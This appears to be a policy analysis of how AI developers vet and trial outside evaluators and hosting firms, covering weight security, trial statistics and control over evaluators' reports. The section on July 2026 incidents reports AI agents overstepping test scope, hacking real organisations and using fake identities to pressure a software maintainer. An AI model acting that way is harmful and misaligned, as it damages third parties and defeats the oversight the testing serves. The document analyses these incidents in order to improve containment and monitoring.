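Selby is a hypothetical company that has just opened a data centre with 2,000 servers. A developer wants to use it in three stages, with Selby hosting public data first, then a model already on sale, and finally the weights of an unreleased model.

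The middle stage carries risk even though the model is already on sale, because its weights may still be secret and a thief who took them could remove the safeguards. The developer therefore picks an old model with modest abilities that it plans to retire within a year.

Admitting a hosting company begins with a role inventory, as it would for an evaluator. The hypervisor in the table is the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones.

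| Role | What the person can reach | Limits from the start | Added for unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility technician | Racks, cables and drives | Work in pairs; no personal devices; old drives shredded on site | Cabinets open only for jobs the developer has approved |
| Network engineer | Switches and links out of the building | A colleague approves every change | The developer sets the outgoing limit and monitors it |
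| Hypervisor administrator | Potentially the memory of any running model | Short-lived logins and recorded sessions | No access; the developer rents whole servers and runs its own software |
| Remote support | Whatever a supplier needs for a repair | A new account for each job, which closes after four hours | No remote logins; the supplier sends an engineer, whom Selby escorts |

The roles in each row of the table need a different kind of check. The facility technician should get the most thorough background check, because someone with physical access to the server can bypass many software controls. The hypervisor administrator also needs close screening until the developer removes that role. The developer can't screen every remote support engineer a supplier might employ, so it limits the support account instead.

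The developer writes down a test for each gate before Selby starts.

| Gate | Evidence from Selby | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before public data | A SOC 2 Type II report for its existing sites, plus lists of owners, suppliers and equipment | The developer opens 50 servers at random and compares them with the list | No unexplained part |
| Before the released model | 90 days of access logs and staff changes | Outside testers, with the ordinary access of each of the four roles, try to remove a one-terabyte decoy | Less than 1% of the decoy gets out |
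| Before unreleased weights | 180 days with the released model and no serious breach | The testers return unannounced; the developer also practises leaving | As above, and all work moved elsewhere within 48 hours |

Selby passes the first gate. Near the end of its 90 days with public data, the testers arrive and look for unused accounts. They find one that Selby opened on day 12, when a supplier repaired a server remotely. The repair took an afternoon, but nobody closed the account, and it still works on day 84.

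The account uses a separate maintenance line, and Selby forgot to apply the outgoing limit to it. At one gigabit a second, the decoy takes a little over two hours to transfer out of the building, and Selby's monitoring team notices after five hours.

The decoy contains random numbers, so nobody has lost anything. If the same thing had happened in the third stage, the developer would have lost its new model to anyone who found the account. The taskforce rated this problem, access persistence, "high". A review of Selby's written policy would have missed it, because the policy required accounts to close after four hours.

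Selby takes 30 days to remove the maintenance line and check every other account. The testers return for five days and this time extract nothing. Selby therefore receives the released model on day 126 instead of day 91, and can't receive unreleased weights before day 306.

During the second stage, the developer gives Selby only 10% of the old model's traffic, so it can cut Selby off at an hour's notice without disappointing many customers. At the third gate, the developer tests this with a practice departure, in which it moves the work away and then checks that Selby has wiped or shredded every drive that held the weights.

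The developer also limits what it does with Selby in the third stage. It starts with short internal tests of the new model, which it could run elsewhere, and leaves long training runs to its established hosts. If a new investor buys part of Selby, Selby must tell the developer within 48 hours, and the developer sends no more weights until it has investigated the investor. It doesn't remove Selby automatically, since most investors are harmless.

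This procedure takes at least nine months, and Selby would have paid for its expensive chips long before the end. It can rent them to other customers in the meantime, but an operator that built its data centre for a single developer could not. Large developers often commit to new sites before they are built. In such cases, the contract should include the gates from the outset and separate payment for capacity from permission to hold weights. Otherwise, the developer will be under heavy pressure to pass a host it has already paid for.

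### What a facility clearance would add

A facility clearance would give the developer information about Selby's owners and senior managers that no test could provide. This is valuable because an owner can replace the careful managers who passed the developer's tests.

But a clearance wouldn't have revealed the account from day 12, because it covers the company's eligibility for classified work and not Selby's monitoring of a supplier's login for a commercial model. A cleared company may also serve its commercial customers from a different building, with uncleared staff. A developer should ask which sites and people the clearance covers.

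Like a small evaluator, Selby would also need a government sponsor. The clearance makes more sense for the few sites that will hold a frontier developer's most dangerous unreleased models, if a government is willing to sponsor them. For other sites, the developer could copy the ownership questions and run its own tests.

### Could encryption replace trust in the host?

Some of this effort would be unnecessary if the host could run a model without being able to read its weights. The secure enclaves that hide an evaluator's questions from a developer can also hide a developer's weights from a host. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and its key service releases the decryption key only after the host's hardware proves that it is running the agreed software.

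RAND recommends this approach, called confidential computing, for protecting weights. Hurel and colleagues list it among their controls against model theft, and Anthropic published a design for it with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. In Selby's case, it would most reduce the risk from the hypervisor administrator, who could manage the servers without reading the memory of a running model. It would also make a supplier's forgotten login less dangerous, because anyone who used it to steal the model would copy an encrypted file.

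Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to prove what software they are running. They could then forge that proof, and they showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. On AMD processors, they extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside protected virtual machines. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind.

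That exclusion may be acceptable to a company worried about hackers on the internet, but physical access is the central problem for a developer worried about its host. The attack takes skill and time with the server, so requiring staff to work in pairs and locking the cabinets would make it much harder. But the developer would want the same measures from a host it had to trust.

Encryption also leaves the developer relying on the chipmaker. Google and Amazon design some of the AI chips they rent out, so a developer using those chips depends on one company for the data center, the hardware and the proof that the hardware works as claimed. An outside laboratory could inspect the design, but it would be hard to confirm that every chip in the data center matched it.

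A host can do harm without reading the model's weights. It can switch off the servers, watch how much traffic a customer sends and when, or delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault. Large training runs are also hard to secure because thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and every link between them needs protection.

Fully homomorphic encryption would let a host compute on data that it could never decrypt, even with full control of the hardware. This would remove most of the need to trust the host with secrets, but it is still far too slow for frontier models.

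Confidential computing is therefore a good reason to relax checks on administrators and remote support, but not on technicians. It may be most useful when the relationship ends. If Selby lost the developer's trust, the developer's key service could immediately stop releasing keys. Copies left on Selby's drives would then be unreadable, unless somebody had already extracted the key, and the developer would no longer have to rely on Selby's assurance that it had destroyed them all.

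## Does passing a check or a trial predict safe conduct?

Marlow and Selby, the hypothetical evaluator and host, both earn wider access by passing checks and trials. Their developers assume that people who have behaved well will continue to, and that easy work on an old model shows how the same people will handle harder work on a new one. A background check depends mainly on the first assumption, and a trial depends on both. Events in July 2026 put both assumptions to the test at two evaluators with long experience and close ties to the largest developers.

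### What went wrong at AISI and Irregular

On 25 July AISI began a cyber evaluation that ran a simulated attack 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all on the live internet and aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with these models.

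Irregular, which runs cyber tests for several leading developers, mistakenly left internet access on during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The prompts incorrectly stated that the models were offline. In four of the six runs, the fictional target had a name that matched a real company's web address, and the model attacked the real company and reached a database of its production data. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

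AISI named several causes. The task was hard, and errors in some prompts made the intended solution look impossible, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was watching the runs live. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. AISI also admits it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

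Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access, which neither company had checked properly. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to human oversight and most of the other problems to internet access controls. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive told Bloomberg in November that the isolation controls had not been configured.

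The two testers differed most in how long the problem went unnoticed. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, at most three days after the first action, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The earliest of the three Irregular incidents dates from April, but nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic searched its transcripts on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic then took about a day to identify all three from evidence that had been in the logs for up to three months.

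### Would a background check have caught it?

The reported causes of these incidents were open connections, unclear scope, faulty prompts and weak monitoring, not disloyal employees, so a background check would not obviously have prevented them. AISI already requires every recruit to its cyber team to pass the government's baseline check.

This is only weak evidence against vetting, which is meant to catch thieves and spies. A spy who succeeded wouldn't appear in an incident report, and two episodes are a small sample.

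Testing the environment before the first run might have helped. For example, someone at Irregular could have tried to reach an outside website from a test machine. Anthropic agrees that checking every internet path beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

AISI would have learned nothing from the same test, because it knew that the connection was open. An inspector would have needed to ask what would stop an agent from acting on a real website. In July, little did except the model's own training and the caution of strangers. AISI concedes that in several cases human vigilance narrowly made the difference between failure and success.

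Clearer instructions would probably have helped at both testers, but instructions are not a reliable safeguard. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, warns against depending solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An inspector should therefore check what the model could reach, assuming that it will ignore its instructions.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a gap in contracts, where the two sides can agree on the right targets and still be wrong about how the environment behaves. The commentary argues that an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup months later should be able to identify which customers' runs used it. A certifier could test this by picking an old run and asking for its exact configuration. If the evaluator can't produce it, the developer will have trouble finding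 out what else went wrong.

### What the testers and developers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. It had also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

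Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones but kept external tests of unreleased models paused for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed them with a new classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also promised to check its vendors more rigorously.

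OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk tests, agrees their scope, handles requests for internet access and decides when a test must stop. Its August statement did not announce a general pause in third-party testing, though Irregular paused the evaluations concerned. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed no new background checks in their reports, which suggests they saw this mainly as a problem of engineering and supervision.

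On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells organisations to state the scope of each task, limit network access to an approved list where possible, attack their own controls before using them, and verify containment before resuming after an incident. It also tells them to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that leaders should be satisfied with a risk assessment before an evaluation begins.

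The Australian guidance adds that testers should practise emergency shutdowns. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI has published its own technical guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. Irregular promised a white paper on safe cyber testing in August but does not appear to have published it by late November.

A certifier could turn much of this into pass-fail tests for evaluators. For example, it could order an emergency shutdown without warning and time the response.

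### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose AISI's rate of 10 runs with incidents in 122, or 8.2%, were typical of a new evaluator's work. Each run would have a 91.8% chance of passing without incident, so a twelve-run trial would have about a 36% chance (0.918^12) of showing no incidents. The developer would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A developer usually faces the reverse question, because it has seen a clean trial and wants to know how bad the true rate could still be. Call the rate *p* and the number of runs *n*. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance of happening:

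(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in Marlow's 40 Stage 1 tests would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 7.5%, which is almost AISI's rate. With no failures in 100 tests, the limit would be 3%.

An ordinary trial is too small to rule out rarer failures. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and a developer would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to show that a rate was that low. Such a rate could still matter, because Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester doing 50,000 runs a year would expect five incidents.

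These figures also assume that somebody notices every failure. In Marlow's Stage 1, the developer reviews only 10% of sessions. If it picks them at random and catches every failure in the ones it reads, it would need 364 runs at AISI's rate, instead of 36, for a 95% chance of finding a failure.

An evaluator could also pass its trial before anyone discovers what happened during it. Stage 1 lasts 20 working days, but the earliest Irregular incidents went unnoticed for about three months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, reports that one Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police that nobody detected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by one of its Gemini models. The developer should therefore keep the trial logs and be able to reopen the decision.

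The runs may also depend on one another. At AISI, one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and reused. According to Irregular, the breaches its customers disclosed stemmed from one issue in a single scenario. When failures cluster like this, 36 runs provide less information than 36 independent ones.

Survey statisticians correct for clustering by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each environment and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With three environments, twelve runs in each and an assumed *r* of 0.2, the 36 runs give about as much information as 11 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a clean trial then rises from about 8% to roughly a quarter. A developer learns more from a few runs in each of many environments than from many runs in one.

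### A new model or task changes the rate

AISI's 8.2% is an average across models that differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance that 12 runs look clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 6% | 13 |
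| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 71% | 104 |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | Up to about 7% | Unknown | Unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 36% | 36 |

If a developer ran a 36-run trial with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have about a 35% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the evaluator then did another 36 runs under the same conditions, with the same staff and procedures but a model like Mythos 5, the developer should expect seven or eight to go wrong.

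This is a serious weakness in Marlow's programme, because the first two stages use an older model and so reveal little about how Marlow's environment will hold up against the new model.

It isn't clear whether the rate will rise or fall. In the Irregular incidents, Anthropic's oldest model kept attacking after it had recognised that a target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but persuaded itself otherwise, while the newest model stopped on its own. Anthropic thinks this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The behaviour of AISI's agents, however, suggests that a more capable model can find more ways to go beyond its task. It makes sense to repeat part of the trial whenever the model changes significantly.

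Harder tasks can change the rate too. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Irregular's incidents usually came late in a simulation, often hundreds of turns in. A trial that stops every run after 50 turns can't reveal a failure that appears after 300, however many runs it includes. The limit of 3/*n* applies only to the kind of run in the trial. Marlow's model had access to five approved sites in Stage 1 and no internet connection in Stage 2, so a clean record in those stages would be almost no evidence of how it would behave in a later project with open access.

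A trial is much better at measuring whether the evaluator notices trouble, because the developer can cause the trouble deliberately. For example, the developer could secretly leave open a connection to a decoy website it owns and time how long the evaluator takes to find it. An evaluator that caught 20 out of 20 such planted faults would probably catch at least 86% of similar ones (at a catch rate of 86%, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.86^20, or about 5%). Irregular's monitoring in the spring would probably have failed such a test, and AISI's would have passed with some delay.

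### How well clearance has predicted conduct

In 2019, more than four million people were eligible for access to US classified information, and prosecutors charge only a handful of them with leaking or spying in a typical year. That count leaves out everyone who hasn't been caught. We also can't tell from it how much the checks contributed, because no government gives the same secrets to a group of people it hasn't checked.

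Official reviews of individual cases are more informative. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents on Discord, an online chat service, and he later received a 15-year prison sentence. The Air Force Inspector General's report of December 2023 found that members of his unit knew of up to four occasions when he had looked too closely at intelligence. A few knew more about what he was doing and deliberately withheld the details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Inspector General concluded that prompt reporting could have shortened the leaks by several months.

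The report also found that Teixeira's unit hadn't known about possible concerns from his clearance process, and might have acted faster if it had. The background check and his conduct at work had both produced warning signs, so this was largely a failure to share and act on evidence. Staged certification would be just as vulnerable to that failure, because logging every session helps a developer little if the person who reads the logs doesn't want to get a colleague into trouble.

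Other cases are closer to a failure of prediction. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. No entry check could have found a plan he didn't yet have. He also passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying.

Spies are also so rare that most of the people flagged by even a good test would be innocent. In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the US National Research Council gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the evidence supported. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. If the threshold were raised so that the test flagged only about 40 loyal employees, it would miss eight of the ten spies. A clearance investigation draws on much more than a polygraph, but it has the same problem.

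The people who carry out checks can also fail to do them properly. In 2014 the US Justice Department alleged that USIS, then the government's largest private supplier of background investigations, had skipped required quality reviews on at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012. Clearances based on those investigations looked the same as any others. USIS settled the following year by giving up at least $30 million in payments.

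### When accredited assessors missed the problem

Certification has failed in similar ways. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the digital certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine, had passed audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers against a European standard. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create more than 500 false certificates. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found outdated software, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. Testers trying to break in unannounced would probably have found at least one of these weaknesses.

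The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, the German body that certified PIP's quality system, inspected the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that it was a victim of the fraud. The testers' second visit to Selby comes without notice, so it would be much harder to prepare for.

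Inspections of financial audits provide something closer to a failure rate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US overseer of auditors, inspects a sample of audits each year. In its 2023 inspections, about 46% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and the accounts may still have been correct. The firms inspected had all registered with the board and employed licensed professionals, but those credentials did not guarantee good work, as the board found by checking finished audits.

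### What data would settle the question

There is no comparable rate for AI evaluators because nobody publishes the number of tests alongside the number of failures. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and believes the true number is over 80. His company sells security services, so he has a stake in the answer, but nobody can currently disprove his estimate. Irregular's report gave no total, only phrases such as "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not test any of the report's claims. AISI did publish the number of runs, which makes the calculation above possible.

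A useful record would list every evaluation, including the uneventful ones. For each, it would give:

- the model, its safeguards and its network access
- the length and difficulty of the task
- the checks and trials that the evaluator had passed beforehand
- any incident or near miss, and how long it took someone to notice

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* calls for near misses to be reported in a common form, so that organisations in different countries can compare them. NIST, NSA and CISA have supplied a starting point by defining a near miss and a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its limits. Their definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, and it does not cover an evaluator who steals a file. A record meant to test whether vetting works would have to count those separately.

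Even a complete record would not show how evaluators that failed the check would have behaved with access, because they never received it. If everyone admitted scored 90% or more, nobody could tell whether those who scored 70% would have done worse. Developers could find out more by admitting a few borderline applicants under close supervision, with old models and sealed environments. They could also assign trial lengths at random and see whether longer trials led to fewer incidents later.

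If a requirement halved the failure rate from 8% to 4%, researchers would need about 550 independent runs with it and 550 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it halved a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 470,000 of each. Comparing organisations is even harder because so few evaluators work on frontier AI.

Planting faults is the quickest way to answer part of the question. A certifier could put the same 20 faults into the environments of ten evaluators, compare the results with each evaluator's vetting level, trial record and certificates, and then track their real incidents for a year or two. A sample of ten would reveal only large differences. The exercise also would not measure disloyalty, where the best evidence will probably remain a few cases uncovered by chance.

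## Who should control admission, payment and publication?

Even if a check predicted conduct perfectly, the company that runs it could use it to keep out critics. Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical cyber evaluator, proposes a researcher who once published an embarrassing report on a developer's safeguards, and the developer rejects her, citing confidentiality. The developer may have learned that she leaked a draft to a journalist, or it may just dislike the report. Neither Marlow nor anyone who later reads its findings can tell which.

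The developer also has power over evaluators it has admitted. It may decide whom they can interview, whether to pay them, what to cut from their report and when to close their accounts. A developer could choose evaluators fairly and still use these powers to get a lenient evaluation.

### Five powers in the 2026 agreements

| Power | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
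|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
| Choosing which employees they meet | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Evaluators can speak directly to staff | OpenAI selects them, and Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Paying for the work | METR uses its own funds | Anthropic pays | Unclear | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
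| Redacting the report | Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Unclear | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public material; no results on internal-only models |
| Ending access early | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No term announced |

METR's agreement with OpenAI is harder to compare because, as Mother Jones points out, OpenAI left the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" undefined. METR can at least set its own priorities within the one training run the agreement covers.

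When OpenAI screens Transluce's staff, it can easily document a failed laptop inspection or a shareholding in a rival. Confidentiality is a vaguer ground for refusal, because a developer could treat any critic as a likely leaker. A developer should refuse someone on that ground only because of something the person has done.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms that thezvi quotes. This has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But some important testimony is about events that left no record, such as a manager telling a team to ignore an alert. OpenAI could keep that testimony out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

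**Payment.** An evaluator that takes no fee still has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. NPR reports METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". An unpaid evaluator also needs donors. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. A firm like Marlow would have to charge someone for its work.

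Redaction terms vary the most. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. For a later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The second arrangement is much better for readers because the evaluator makes the final decision about the text.

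Apollo Research negotiated a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". If Apollo concludes that a model tried to switch off its monitoring, and OpenAI removes the transcripts that show this, Apollo can still publish the conclusion and tell readers that they can't check it because OpenAI removed the evidence. This gives OpenAI a reason not to redact, since an unexplained gap could look worse than the transcripts. The right doesn't help with records that Apollo never knew existed.

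Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, it can't publish results about internal-only models, a serious restriction because internal models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

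Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is fair if the delay has a limit, because otherwise a company could delay an unwelcome report by never finishing the repair. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw, then publish whether or not the company has finished.

**Ending access.** None of the public descriptions appears to explain who can end an assessment early, or on what grounds. In practice the developer can, because it controls the accounts and the building. It must be able to suspend someone immediately if it suspects theft. A contract could allow that and still require it to give written reasons for ending an assessment permanently. The contract could also let the evaluator publish what it had found by then, so that the developer couldn't suppress a finding by ending the work.

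### September's pledge and November's terms

Apollo Research, one of the assessors in OpenAI's November programme, has also been one of its sharpest critics. In September, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo then accepted less access for its pilot, which it presented as a step towards embedded evaluation. By 4 December it was calling the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the job to "one part of one model's training".

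Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Apollo's choice fits that view, because an evaluator that rejects poor terms gets no access.

Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check the claim about OpenAI's control against the published terms.

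Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing its main safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors have a process for obtaining official statements about things they learn informally.

Neither reply claims that these terms amount to "employee-like access". OpenAI has a better case that a first phase should be narrow. That case would be more convincing if OpenAI had published what the assessors must do to get the rest of the access.

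### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, was already its business partner. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to large companies. A harsh report from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, could therefore make it harder for another part of Accenture to sell Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

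Anthropic has been open about the fee but not about this conflict. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent and there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. In the long term, it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reports. Neither company addressed the joint business group in its press release. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic didn't respond.

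Accenture's size is an argument in its favor, since it has staff that METR lacks and doesn't depend on Anthropic for most of its income. The evaluators behind the letter also have an interest, because some of them want the same work. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is head of governance at Transluce. But the forum's condition has a good precedent. After the Enron accounting scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services, such as designing financial computer systems, to the public companies they audit. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic plainly doesn't meet the forum's condition, and assigning the evaluation to Faculty doesn't fix that if both businesses have the same owner.

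### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The *Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to excerpts quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

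Balesni and Korbak said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* recounts a letter to OpenAI's board in which the two and a third researcher said they had acted within their duties.

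OpenAI disputed their account. Its research leaders said in a note of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the letter described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

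OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a legitimate rule while telling an evaluator something it should know. Either way, the effect on other staff is a problem. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators.

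A developer could reduce that fear with a short written rule. It might let staff discuss any safety matter with an embedded evaluator inside the approved environment, except for listed subjects such as customers' data. Employees couldn't lose their jobs for following the rule, but OpenAI could still dismiss someone who sent files to a private phone. The rule would also protect the developer by keeping sensitive conversations on its own systems.

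### The evaluators' conditions and the developers' replies

The forum's letter set five conditions for embedded evaluation. The 2026 arrangements meet some of them much better than others.

| Condition | The arrangements so far |
|---|---|
| Independence | METR and Transluce take no fee; Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| A range of evaluators | OpenAI admitted four organisations, but gave each a different task |
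| Openness about findings | Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work |
| Protection from retaliation | In dispute since OpenAI's dismissals |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | METR comes close at Anthropic; no assessor has it at OpenAI |

The forum's separate standard, AEF-1, works mainly through disclosure. Evaluators answer questions about their conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under. After testing OpenAI's Astra model, SecureBio used AEF-1 to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to five business days, that SecureBio received four, and that at least 20 are often necessary according to the standard. Readers can therefore see how rushed the testing was. But using AEF-1 didn't get SecureBio the other 16 days, and an evaluator with little bargaining power may have to keep reporting the same shortfall.

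Developers have three main reasons for resisting such conditions. The first is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that embedded work can put these secrets at greater risk than remote testing does, because evaluators come across sensitive information by accident. That risk justifies cutting a training method from a report, but not the finding that the method made a model deceptive.

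Security can justify delaying a publication as well as redacting it. If METR finds a gap in the monitoring of a developer's agents, publishing the details the next day could help someone exploit it. The developer has much less reason to keep the finding secret once it has closed the gap.

Legal exposure is a more awkward reason for a developer to restrict evaluators. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court might order an evaluator to hand over notes about such incidents, so a developer's lawyers have good reason to limit what evaluators write down. Charnock and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on procedures for compelled disclosure. A developer can reasonably protect its lawyers' advice, but it shouldn't be able to hide an incident because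 the facts would help someone sue.

Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any cut was material to the conclusions. Apollo's terms are close to this. Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, so that it can't simply ignore an unwelcome report.

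### Remedies and their precedents

**Written reasons** are the easiest remedy to provide. US clearance applicants already get them, as far as national security allows. They help only if they are specific. Marlow can respond to "two laptops had unencrypted disks", but not to "security concerns".

**An appeal to an outside body** would help when the two sides disagree about the reasons. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI's governance. The northern California court's model order for patent cases offers a stronger form of appeal. If the two sides can't agree about an expert, a judge decides, and the owner of the source code has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that person. An evaluation contract could give the judge's role to an arbitrator, who would sign the same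 confidentiality terms and rule within a week.

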